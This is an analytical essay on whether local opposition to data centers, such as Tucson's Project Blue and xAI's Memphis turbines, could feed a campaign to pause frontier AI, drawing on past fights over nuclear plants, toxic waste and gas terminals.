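The LessWrong author thinks real events have already confirmed the trial's result. The post compares about 300 people at a London march in February 2026, which PauseAI helped to organize, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less time than marching. It would be fairer to compare the petition with PauseAI's British campaign, which tens of thousands of people signed up to in September 2026, six months after extinction had come last in the trial there. The events that prompted those sign-ups may have made the trial's ranking out of date, at least for a while.

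Averages can also mislead because protests depend on a small minority. A theme that most people care little about could still draw a large crowd if one person in a thousand cared enough to travel. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for such people in the Seismic survey and identified a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who join protests much more often than the average citizen. Members of this group worry most about their own jobs and finances, which supports the case for everyday harms as a basis for opposition. However, the researchers singled out the group partly because its members were worried about AI and their jobs, so other frequent protesters may have different priorities.

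### Whether one worry crowds out another

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk distract people from the damage AI does now, as critics of extinction campaigns have long argued. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the stories increased concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about present harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). If people had only a fixed amount of concern about AI, the stories would have reduced their concern about present harms.

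*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly judges that attention to immediate harms in public debate and policy has held steady or even grown alongside discussion of extinction. The experiments don't show what happens inside institutions. Readers can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but foundations have limited grant money and regulators have limited staff, so work on one could still take resources from the other.

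Hoes and Gilardi's finding is good news for anyone who wants to combine the two kinds of complaint, but it concerns how extinction stories affect worries about present harms. A movement built on everyday harms depends instead on how messages about power bills or chatbots affect support for a frontier pause. Such messages could raise support by making people distrust AI companies in general, or lower it by convincing them that the problem is a bad electricity tariff or an unsafe product, which lawmakers can fix without a pause.

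Researchers could show one group a message about a present harm, a second group a message about extinction, a third both messages and a fourth neither. They would then ask everyone about a pause and about narrower remedies, since someone who supports a pause may support every kind of restriction. Asking people to choose one demand to campaign for would reveal more, because it would show whether they still choose a pause when they could choose an age limit or a ban on the local data center instead.

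Engagious told its groups about both kinds of harm but asked them about safety rules, not a pause, and the British participants signed a petition for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues do not aim for a pause either. They hope that anger over harms such as a teenager's suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later be used against catastrophic risks. They warn that the pressure could fade once lawmakers have restricted chatbots by age, and they think campaigners can prevent this only by presenting each harm as evidence of a wider failure to govern AI.

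## Nuclear plants, toxic waste and gas terminals: when local fights went national

An experiment can measure how people respond to a message about AI, but not what they come to want after several years of opposing a building near their homes. Earlier local fights in the United States against nuclear plants, chemical dumps and gas terminals provide some evidence on that. Some grew into regional or national campaigns, but the people in them did not always turn against the technology. Opponents of nuclear plants came to demand an end to all reactors, while the protests at Love Canal led to a law on cleaning up chemical waste.

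### Seabrook and the Clamshell Alliance

In 1969, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, a small utility, proposed building two nuclear reactors in the coastal town of Seabrook. Residents worried about the clam flats and fisheries, and some doubted that the company could afford the plant. In early 1976, Seabrook and several nearby towns voted against the plant at their annual meetings. The company and the state continued with the project, and federal regulators approved construction in June. The regulators had never refused a permit for a nuclear plant, according to Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*, a history told from the protesters' side.

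Less than three weeks later, opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance and prepared to occupy the construction site. Police arrested 18 people there on 1 August 1976 and about 180 three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 around 1,800 people from some 32 states walked onto the site, and police arrested 1,415 of them. It was one of the largest mass arrests in American history, according to HISTORY.com's *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site*. The state held them in jails and National Guard armories and released the last of them, more than 500 people, 13 days later.

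People in other states could easily copy the alliance's way of organizing, without money or permission from New Hampshire. Participants trained in nonviolence and joined "affinity groups", whose few members looked after one another and made decisions by consensus. Local groups sent representatives to a coordinating committee. After the 1977 arrests, people elsewhere set up the same structure under names such as Abalone, Palmetto and Sunflower. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former Clamshell staff member, describes protests at nuclear sites from Maine to California.

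Clamshell borrowed the idea of an occupation from Wyhl, a West German village where protesters occupied a reactor site in 1975 and stopped the plant. An essay from the SSRC, an American social science organization, describes the region around Wyhl as deeply conservative and largely rural. Officials dismissed its farmers and winegrowers as NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), people who would accept the same project somewhere else.

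The Clamshell Alliance opposed nuclear power itself from the beginning. Its *Founding Statement* (1976) set out to stop the Seabrook plant, help halt nuclear development across New England and reassert citizens' right to decide the future of their own communities. Its *Declaration of Nuclear Resistance* (1977) went further and demanded a permanent end to building and exporting nuclear plants anywhere. It also called for retraining and union-level wages for workers who would lose their jobs.

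This only partly supports the idea that people who fight a building come to oppose the technology inside it. Many of the founders had already campaigned on civil rights, the Vietnam War or the environment, and they welcomed help from anti-nuclear activists in western Massachusetts, so the move from a local complaint to a general one was a short one. The nuclear case also differs from AI because fear of radiation from one reactor is a reason to fear every reactor, while hating the noise of a data center is not a reason to object to a language model.

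The alliance's growth also caused trouble. It planned to bring 18,000 occupiers to Seabrook in June 1978, but by then fences surrounded the site, and members disagreed about whether to cut them. Some residents who had offered their land as campsites withdrew because they feared violence. New Hampshire's attorney general then offered the alliance a legal rally on the site, and its coordinating committee accepted without seeking the usual consensus. About 20,000 people came, including many locals who would never have risked arrest. Members who wanted an occupation felt betrayed and later formed a rival group. The alliance never regained the numbers or credibility it had in 1977.

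### What stopped new reactors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A Clamshell staff member recalled in Waging Nonviolence (2024) that calls came in from activists and journalists around the world. Later that year, a coalition of 100 anti-nuclear organizations blockaded the New York Stock Exchange, where police arrested more than 1,000 people, and an anti-nuclear concert and rally drew 200,000. The accident gave the movement its largest crowds, and frightened people could join groups that already existed across the country.

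Phil Stone, a former member of a Clamshell affiliate, argued in a press release from the Clamshell Alliance (2024) that the groups Seabrook inspired helped bring reactor construction to a near-total halt. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power and stopped the American reactor fleet from growing.

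The dates of the orders are a problem for both explanations. American utilities placed their last order for a reactor in 1978, the year before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*). About 40% of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey 2013, *Three Mile Island*).

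Koomey and Hultman attribute much of the decline to weak demand. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, enough to double in roughly ten years. After the 1973 and 1979 oil shocks, growth fell to around 3%, at which doubling would take more than 23 years. Utilities that had ordered reactors based on the old forecasts no longer needed them. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but they had 27% in 1974 and at least 30% every year from 1975 to 1984. Interest rates of up to 20% then made large construction loans extremely expensive. A 1978 law also let independent companies compete to supply power, so investors, instead of a utility's customers, began to bear the risk of an overpriced plant.

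Koomey and Hultman accept that safety rules introduced after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, and they list the industry's loss of credibility among the causes of its decline. Their figures cannot fully separate the effect of protest from that of cost, because legal delays cost money and opponents had been challenging Seabrook in hearings since soon after 1969. But the mass occupations cannot have started the slump, because they began in 1976, when utilities already had far more capacity than they needed.

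The slump may have helped start the protests. In *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, Adair (2001) argues that politicians and industry supporters responded to nuclear power's financial trouble by defending it openly, which gave opponents a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. Seabrook fits this account, since the state overrode the towns' votes. If Adair is right, the movement grew against an industry already in decline. AI companies, by contrast, have record construction budgets in 2026.

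Local opponents may have done the most damage at Seabrook by complaining about their bills. The utility wanted to charge customers for the plant long before it produced any electricity. Hugh Gallen, a Democrat, won the 1978 election for governor largely by opposing the charge, then signed a law against it. The company cancelled one of the two reactors after spending $900 million on it and filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. The other reactor began commercial operation in 1990, 11 years late, at a cost of $6.2 billion, more than six times the original price. Voters could object to the charge without opposing nuclear power. A narrow complaint about who pays can therefore weaken a project that depends on the money, although it did not stop Seabrook's remaining reactor.

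### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Love Canal was a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a trench where Hooker Chemical had buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in the 1940s and early 1950s. The company sold the land to the school board for a dollar, and the board built an elementary school there. In 1978, after reading newspaper reports about the waste, a resident named Lois Gibbs asked the board to move her sick son to another school, but it refused. She went door to door with a petition, heard about illnesses in other families and became the leader of the Love Canal Homeowners Association.

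New York State agreed in August 1978 to buy the homes closest to the trench. Hundreds of families farther away had the same fears but got no offer, so the association kept protesting. In May 1980 residents held two officials of the federal Environmental Protection Agency in the association's office for several hours. Two days later President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency that allowed the remaining families to leave. At Love Canal, a remedy for some residents gave the others a stronger complaint, although a remedy can also take away people's reason to protest.

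Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980. The law taxed oil and chemical companies to pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. It also let the government make polluters pay for a cleanup, even if the dumping had been legal at the time.

An article on the left-wing site ZNetwork calls the movement against toxic waste perhaps the closest precedent for opposition to data centers. It says hundreds of communities discovered that they too lived near dumps, formed a nationwide movement and won the Superfund law. The movement's part in passing the law is less clear from the order of events. The Carter administration proposed a cleanup fund in 1979, and Gibbs founded her national network, the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes, in 1981, after the law had passed. One local fight that got national news coverage seems to have done more to get the law passed than a national organization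 did.

The network grew afterward, partly because the Superfund law required the government to list the country's worst waste sites, which alerted more people to the dumps near them. The Clearinghouse advised residents on organizing, helped them understand technical reports and put them in touch with groups elsewhere that had been through the same thing.

Superfund dealt with cleanup and who should pay for it, but did not restrict which chemicals companies could make. Gibbs's network had a more ambitious aim, expressed as "not in anyone's backyard". It helped residents oppose new dumps and incinerators wherever companies proposed them, on the theory that companies with nowhere cheap to put their waste would produce less of it. The network wanted to change how the chemical industry operated, but did not call for ending it. Its approach still shows how people could use siting fights to put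 pressure on a technology without first persuading every neighbor to oppose the technology itself.

### Gas terminals: from "not here" to "not anywhere"

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. In the early 2000s, energy companies expected the United States to need more imported gas and proposed coastal terminals to turn the liquid back into gas. Boudet (2010), in *Contentious politics in liquefied natural gas facility siting*, counted more than 50 terminals proposed since 2000, of which only five were operating.

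Boudet (2011), in *From NIMBY to NIABY*, found that local fights against the terminals joined into regional movements on the Gulf Coast and the West Coast, but not in the Northeast. NIABY stands for "not in anyone's backyard", the position that Gibbs's network had taken on waste.

On the Gulf Coast, the dispute was mostly about how terminals would warm the gas. Some companies wanted to use seawater in an "open loop" system, which kills fish eggs and larvae. A "closed loop" system avoids most of that harm by burning some of the gas for heat. Fishermen and environmentalists, who often disagreed about other things, both opposed the open-loop terminals. In 2006 Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, vetoed an open-loop terminal called Main Pass. The developer switched to a closed loop and won approval. The Gulf movement could therefore oppose open-loop terminals along the whole coast and still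 accept gas imports.

The West Coast campaign came closer to opposing the technology. A coalition called Ratepayers for Affordable Clean Energy connected opponents of different terminals and argued that imported gas would hold back renewable energy. That argument applied to every terminal, however safe or remote. McAdam and Boudet's *Putting Social Movements in their Place* mentions the coalition, along with a Global LNG Summit and an LNG email list.

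In the Northeast, people could defeat a gas terminal without building a wider movement. Residents of Harpswell, Maine, rejected one by 55% to 45% despite the governor's support and the promise of 50 permanent jobs and $8 million in revenue. Oil & Gas Journal's *Public resistance narrowing LNG options in North America* reports that residents objected mainly to the project's size and the harm to local fisheries. Keeping the terminal out of Harpswell was enough to address both objections.

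Boudet's dissertation examined 13 proposals and concluded that mobilization was "sufficient but not necessary for project failure". Projects failed where residents mobilized, but some also failed where they did not. The finding probably overstates the power of protest, because roughly nine in ten of the proposed terminals were not operating. If six communities had mobilized with no effect, and each project had a 90% chance of failing anyway, there would still be a 53% chance that all six failed.

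Most of the proposals probably failed because the market changed. Medlock (2025) compares a license for an LNG terminal to an option, which a company uses only if it expects to make money, and cites the import terminals of the early 2000s as an example. Fracking then produced so much American gas that the country needed few imports. By 2023 the United States was the world's largest exporter of LNG, according to Audubon's *Soaring Gas Exports Are Putting the Squeeze on Gulf Coast Habitat*. As with reactors, the number of projects abandoned is a poor measure of the number that protesters stopped.

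### The places where nothing happened

Seabrook and Love Canal are famous because people there protested on an unusual scale. Anyone who studies only such places will overestimate how often an unwanted project leads to a movement. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome the research is supposed to explain.

The sociologist Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid this by choosing communities before they knew whether anyone had protested. They picked 20 places where companies had proposed large energy projects risky enough to need a federal environmental review. Many of the projects were LNG terminals, and some were nuclear facilities. They interviewed people, read local newspapers and examined official documents.

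Only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, which McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls short-lived and very tame. The researchers counted 28 protests, 24 of them in that community. Nobody was injured or arrested at any of them. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs and investment.

The 5% figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 20 places were a random sample of communities facing such projects, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. The figure also depends on what counts as a movement. Residents can write letters, speak at hearings or sue without holding a protest, and in her own study of 13 LNG proposals Boudet described one kind of response as acceptance and four as opposition. Opposition was therefore more common than movements. This matters for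 data centers, where a crowded zoning meeting may be enough to stop a project.

*Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects* (McAdam and Boudet, 2012) uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to explain the differences. Researchers score each community from 0 to 1 on conditions such as the risk of the project, economic hardship and the strength of local organizations, then look for combinations that go together with high or low opposition. McAdam and Boudet call these combinations "recipes". For example, a serious risk might lead to protest in a town with experienced organizers but not in one that badly needs jobs.

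In a dissertation that used a similar approach, Boudet found that communities with many resources mobilized whatever the level of threat. Poorer or less organized communities were more likely to mobilize if the threat was high and they saw a political opening. The severity of a harm is therefore a poor predictor of where people will protest.

Few protests are about national issues. McAdam and Boudet (2012) report in *From Not in My Backyard to Not in Anyone's Backyard* that in a study of protest events in Chicago between 1970 and 2000, only 6% had a national focus, while nearly three-quarters concerned the city or a neighborhood. These are shares of events, not protesters, so a few national marches could still have attracted a large share of the protesters.

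Hager is more optimistic, arguing in the introduction to a collection of studies on NIMBY protests that such protests often lead to wider political and technological change. Wyhl is a good example, but it is also the kind of famous case McAdam warns about. The two views are compatible if local movements rarely form but sometimes have large effects when they do. Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 blocked or delayed projects in early 2026 needs the same caution, because it does not show how many communities accepted a data center without much argument.

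### How local fights join together

The movements against LNG terminals show that a regional campaign can form even when most affected communities stay quiet, as long as organizers connect the few that are active.

News of a tactic or a victory often travels between people who already know one another, such as friends, colleagues and members of the same organization, a process that Boudet calls relational diffusion. A protest can also create these ties. The people arrested at Seabrook in 1977 came from many states and spent up to two weeks locked up together, holding workshops and planning. Those who lived near other nuclear plants went home knowing people who could help them.

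Personal contacts rarely reach every town with the same problem, so somebody has to link groups that don't know each other, which researchers call brokerage. Gibbs's Clearinghouse did this for people who lived near toxic waste, and Ratepayers for Affordable Clean Energy did it for opponents of gas terminals. Bringing in an existing organization is usually easier than building one. McAdam's example is the Montgomery bus boycott of the 1950s, when ministers persuaded their congregations that staying off segregated buses was part of their Christian duty. He suspects that the status of the person asking matters more than the wording of the message, though he admits there is almost no research on what makes these attempts succeed.

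After people meet, they still need to agree on what is wrong and who is to blame. In an experiment that McAdam describes, researchers paid 33 groups to discuss a gas station owner's dispute with an oil company. The person in charge then pressed them increasingly hard to make statements that would help the company in court. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted, even though the manipulation had become obvious. The groups needed to agree that they faced an injustice before they would act together.

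Connecting two complaints in this way is called frame bridging. On the Gulf Coast, fishermen cared about their catch and environmentalists cared about marine life, and both could blame the terminals' use of seawater. Their shared account covered only what they agreed on. A coalition of people worried about power bills, chatbots and extinction could similarly agree that AI companies have too much power without agreeing on a pause in frontier AI development.

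Activists can also bring a broader cause to a local dispute. In Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon territory, residents protested against plans to replace an old diesel plant with gas generators. Neville and Weinthal (2016), in *Scaling up site disputes*, argue that activists used this dispute to advance a broader environmental movement by linking the generators to distant gas extraction. If they are right, people who already opposed fracking found a local project that made their concern easier to act on, so the broader movement did not grow out of the siting fight.

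Boudet adds a mechanism called certification, in which a recognized authority endorses the opponents' case. When a government scientist or a governor confirms that a project could do harm, the developer has a harder time dismissing the objections as selfish.

Local groups have the most reason to combine when only a higher authority can give them what they want. Harpswell's residents could reject a gas terminal themselves. The towns around Seabrook voted too, but state and federal regulators could ignore the results, so opponents turned to a wider public. At Love Canal, the families needed more money than their city could provide. An offshore gas terminal required federal approval, and a governor could veto it, which gave fishermen and environmentalists from different places a single person to lobby.

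The same reasoning suggests that local success can keep a movement small. Where a county can refuse a data center, residents may win without needing help from Congress, and then stop organizing. No county can impose a pause on frontier AI development, so supporters of a pause may find more recruits where a state or federal government has overruled local objections.

A later fight over liquefied natural gas (LNG) exports reached the White House. Organizers on the Gulf Coast spent years opposing export terminals once companies began building them, and climate activists made the exports a national test of President Joe Biden's policies, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Unlikely Coalition Behind Biden's Liquefied Natural Gas Pivot*. One organizer in the coalition's climate wing wrote in Common Dreams that he began writing about the exports only in late summer 2023,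 and organizing after that. In January 2024 Biden paused new export approvals nationwide. Existing terminals kept running, and President Donald Trump ended the pause when he returned to office a year later.

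## Two local data center fights: Tucson and Memphis

Opponents of a data center in Tucson, Arizona, won a vote in August 2025, but by December 2026 the developer was building it just outside the city's control. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines for months before residents got a hearing on them. The turbines powered Colossus, a data center where xAI trains frontier models. The planned operator in Tucson was Amazon Web Services, which stores data and hosts websites for other organizations.

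### Project Blue's secret customer

Pima County, which includes Tucson, owned 290 acres of desert southeast of the city, the site of a planned data center that officials called Project Blue. In 2023 the county promised to keep Amazon's name secret for five years or until the project was finished, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025). On 17 June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone the land and sell it to a developer, Beale Infrastructure.

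The local news site AZ Luminaria identified Amazon about five weeks later from a one-page county document. The county administrator said her staff should have blacked out the name. Tucson's mayor said she had not known the company's name. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who had voted for the sale, complained that he had not known about the secrecy agreement.

In the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, the city manager defended such agreements as standard practice, because companies do not want competitors to learn their plans, but conceded that they had "constrained fact-sharing". A consultant estimated that the project's first phase would bring 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent jobs and $250 million in tax revenue over ten years. Residents had already been hearing alarming figures about water for weeks when the city published these estimates.

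### How much water it would have used

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Evaporative cooling removes that heat by evaporating water, the way sweat cools skin, so the city cannot collect and reuse the water. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the data center could use city water for cooling.

The estimates look less contradictory in the same units:

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Gallons a day |
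|---|---|---|
| Tucson Spotlight's *Data center’s environmental impact raises alarm in Pima County* | The most the project could use | 5,000,000 |
| City of Tucson | Two sites at full size, on average | About 1,700,000 |
| City of Tucson's *Project Blue Community Meeting Presentation* (2025) | First phase only | About 390,000 |
| Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* | Wells for the later, air-cooled design | About 86,000 |

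The highest figure was roughly three times the city's own estimate. It matches the top of the range that Watershed Management Group's *Pima County’s Plan to Add Multiple Data Centers* gave for data center campuses in general. But opponents were right that the project would be very large. According to This Is Tucson, it would have become the biggest customer of both the water utility and the power utility. The first phase alone would have used as much water as 1,760 houses, or one golf course.

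Most of this would have been reclaimed water, which is mainly treated wastewater, and the two sites would have used about 6% of the city's supply. The city manager promised that the project would not deplete Tucson's water. That promise depended on Beale replacing every gallon or paying the city about $750 per acre-foot (about 326,000 gallons) to replace it. Critics doubted that the city could enforce this. The city also uses the reclaimed water it does not sell, storing some underground and releasing some into the Santa Cruz River.

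### The council's vote and Amazon's exit

On 6 August 2025 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations, before a crowd of more than 100 opponents. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) quotes Vivek Bharathan of the No Desert Data Center Coalition as saying, "I had hope but zero expectations." Beale had already told the area's council member that it would build in the region whatever the city decided, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn*.

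In September Beale announced that it would use air cooling and no longer needed city water for its servers. Air-cooled systems can circulate the same liquid in a closed loop while fans carry the heat away, but they often use more electricity. The opponents' success on water may therefore have increased the project's demand for power. Councilman Paul Cunningham was suspicious of the timing and told KGUN 9 that after the vote "all of a sudden they had air-cooling technology".

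Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star in December that Amazon had withdrawn because its operations were incompatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead. Beale would not confirm or deny Amazon's departure. If the sources were right, the campaign drove away a customer but did not stop the project.

The county's sale originally depended on the city annexing the site, but the county went ahead without annexation. On 16 December its supervisors, again voting 3–2, approved a binding agreement with Beale that included $15 million in community investments. The sale closed on 24 December for more than $27 million.

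### Who pays for the power

When a utility builds lines, substations or power plants for a data center, regulators usually let it recover the cost from customers over many years. Suppose the new equipment costs $50 million a year and the data center pays $30 million of that. If the utility has 400,000 other customers, each pays an extra $50 a year. They could owe more if the data center closed early. But a data center can also lower their bills if it pays more than it costs to serve, because the extra money helps cover the fixed costs that all customers share. The city's page made this argument for Project Blue.

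In some regions, large new electricity users can also raise bills through capacity prices. Power plant owners sell a promise to be available when demand peaks, and an auction sets a single price that all of them receive. Suppose owners offer 100 units of capacity at $50 each, and the next unit is offered at $200. If buyers need 101 units, they pay $200 for every unit, so the total cost rises from $5,000 to $20,200 although demand grew by only 1%. This can happen in PJM, the power market that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. Neither Tucson nor Memphis gets its power through such an auction, so the dispute over bills in both cities is mainly about who pays for new equipment.

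Arizona's utility regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, approved Project Blue's power agreement 4–1 after a nine-hour meeting on 3 December 2025. The agreement covers 286 megawatts, which Tucson Electric Power can supply from resources it had already planned. The utility says in its *Data Center Campus Proposal* that a termination fee, financial guarantees and minimum payments would protect other customers if the project failed.

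The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, objected that the agreement let the utility and its customer depart from approved rates. She asked for a rehearing and later appealed in court. The commission's chair replied that without the agreement, the utility could still have served the project, but with fewer protections for everyone else (AZ Luminaria, 2026).

The No Desert Data Center Coalition overstated its case when it said energy bills "skyrocket" wherever large technology companies build. The project had not opened, and the 14% rate increase that Tucson Electric Power sought in 2025 was separate from it. Cunningham's narrower concern, that nobody could guarantee residents wouldn't pay some of the cost, is easier to defend. The approved agreement covers less than a quarter of the 1.3 gigawatts that one supervisor said the project would eventually demand.

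### Building outside the city

Opponents kept looking for other ways to stop Project Blue. In January 2026 the coalition sued to cancel the rezoning, alleging in its *Special Action Complaint* (2026) that a meeting agenda had misled the public. In May the city found that a contractor had taken a portable city water meter to the site, and it refused to let the project use city water even for construction, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*. Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that a recycling business then stopped selling water to the builders after a public backlash.

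None of this stopped construction. State officials had permitted a company linked to the project to drill two wells after finding that the wells would not affect others nearby. By December 2026 crews had drilled them, and Beale said it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028. The wells may pump far less water than the original design would have used, but they draw on groundwater instead of treated wastewater.

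The campaign did change some rules. Tucson now requires large water users to apply for service and show how they will conserve water. The county must name companies before it votes on their projects. However, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) found that the county's reforms did not cover older agreements, including one for a data center near the town of Sahuarita.

### Colossus and its gas turbines

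xAI opened Colossus in southwest Memphis in 2024. It wanted more electricity than the grid could supply at once, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that formerly enslaved people founded after the Civil War. Residents there had helped defeat an oil pipeline in 2021, so they already had experience of organizing.

Gas turbines burn fuel hot enough that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These irritate the lungs and react with other pollutants in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Turbines also release carbon dioxide, fine particles and formaldehyde. Operators can turn most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water by injecting ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst.

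AZ Luminaria reported in July 2025 that none of the 35 temporary turbines in Memphis had the controls that federal law usually requires, and attributed this to a regulatory loophole. The nearby area leads Tennessee in hospital admissions for asthma. One resident complained of being unable to breathe at home while other people could. But southwest Memphis also has an oil refinery and other heavy industry, so the asthma rate is not a measure of how much harm the turbines added. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, though critics objected that the tests left out ozone.

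The Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after residents had urged it at a hearing to refuse. By then xAI had been running turbines for about a year.

### The expansion into Mississippi

xAI built a second data center in Memphis, Colossus 2, and a power plant for it across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines there needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. xAI installed them between August and December.

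The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the NAACP alleges that xAI had at least 27 turbines in Southaven with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour if they ran at full power all year. Catalytic controls can often remove around 90% of nitrogen oxides, which would cut the total to about 170 tons without reducing the power available for training models.

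The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). It later argued that the data center was critical to the military (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). In October, the court refused to end the case. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, hoping to establish that it has the power to end the case.

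On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the lawsuit continue. She found that the Mississippi regulator had given xAI fair notice of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation lasting a year. The ruling removes xAI's main legal justification for operating without a permit, but the NAACP still has to prove its claims.

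Other neighbors have sued over everyday nuisances. Residents of a Mississippi suburb say noise from the power plant has lowered their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. People living near the Memphis data center filed their own proposed class action in September 2026, Akers reports in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center*.

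### Why permits help protesters

Tucson published a list of six meetings and votes on Project Blue between July and November 2025. Opponents knew where to go, on which evening, and that they needed to persuade only four of the seven people who would decide. The meetings also brought together strangers with the same complaint, and each date gave them a reason to act that week.

This advantage, which pause campaigners lack, helps explain how the coalition mobilized hundreds of people in and around one city. The coalition credits "thousands of Tucsonans" with the council's decision. But other groups could also bring people to hearings. In nearby Marana in January 2026, union members in orange safety vests spoke at a hearing in support of the construction jobs that another Beale data center would bring, and the council approved the rezoning without a dissenting vote.

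A permit helps opponents only if the developer needs it. Tucson could withhold water and annexation, so Beale redesigned the project to need neither. In Southaven, the regulator exempted xAI's turbines from the permit that residents might have contested before the turbines were installed. That left a lawsuit, which a few plaintiffs and their lawyers can pursue without mass support. The suit took six months to get past xAI's first objections, and the company kept its turbines during that time.

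Defeat at higher levels of government led Tucson's activists to widen their campaign, as the earlier fights over reactors and gas terminals would suggest, but their demands stayed the same. They traveled to Phoenix for the state hearing, threatened to vote out the commissioners and shared their methods with groups elsewhere in the country.

### What residents asked for

A petition against Project Blue demanded "not one drop for data" and asked officials to protect the desert, its water and its energy supply. Other opponents wanted an end to secret negotiations, and some campaigned for Tucson to replace its private electric company with a public one. In Memphis and Southaven, residents and the NAACP asked for clean air, quiet, pollution controls and compensation. None of these demands would limit how capable AI models become.

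The lawsuits are weak evidence of what people think about AI, because a court hearing a Clean Air Act case can order a company to control its emissions but not to pause training. The Tucson coalition's demands had no such limit. When Amazon withdrew, the coalition announced that "the AI bubble is about to burst" and blamed Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk for harming communities. This is hostility toward AI companies in general, which some pause campaigners hope to build on. But people who expect AI to fail commercially have little reason to fear that it will soon escape human control.

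Even complete victories in both fights would do little to pause frontier AI development. Defeating Project Blue would have stopped a campus planned for a cloud computing company. If the NAACP wins, xAI could install pollution controls and keep training models at Colossus 2.

The two fights may soon involve the same company. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which in November 2026 proposed a data center in Cochise County that would be Arizona's largest, according to *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026).

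## How data center opposition grew from towns to states

Residents had defeated data centers in several American towns before Tucson's council voted on Project Blue. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it the following month. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon data center, according to Data Center Watch. By December 2026, opponents had a national coalition, New York had a statewide moratorium, and voters in nine states had sided against data centers on the same day.

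### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most accounts of this growth rely on figures from Data Center Watch, which counts a project as blocked when local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. It counts a project as delayed when the project has fallen behind its original timetable, for instance because of a lawsuit or a longer review, but the developer is still seeking approval.

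A blocked project can reappear elsewhere. The first survey counted about $18 billion of blocked projects, including a $14 billion campus near Phoenix that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a proposal on a new site as a separate project, so the $14 billion stayed in the total. It also warns that power supply, tax incentives and market conditions can hold up a project that faces local opposition.

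For 2025, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives the total value, and Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) gives the number of groups. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* covers the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – March 2025 | Not comparable | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
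| All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | 396 |
| January – March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April – June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

The number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026 but rose by only ten in the next three. Organizing may have slowed once almost every state had some opposition, or the researchers may have spent the winter finding groups that already existed. The count of 142 covered only 28 states, so part of the increase since then comes from searching more states.

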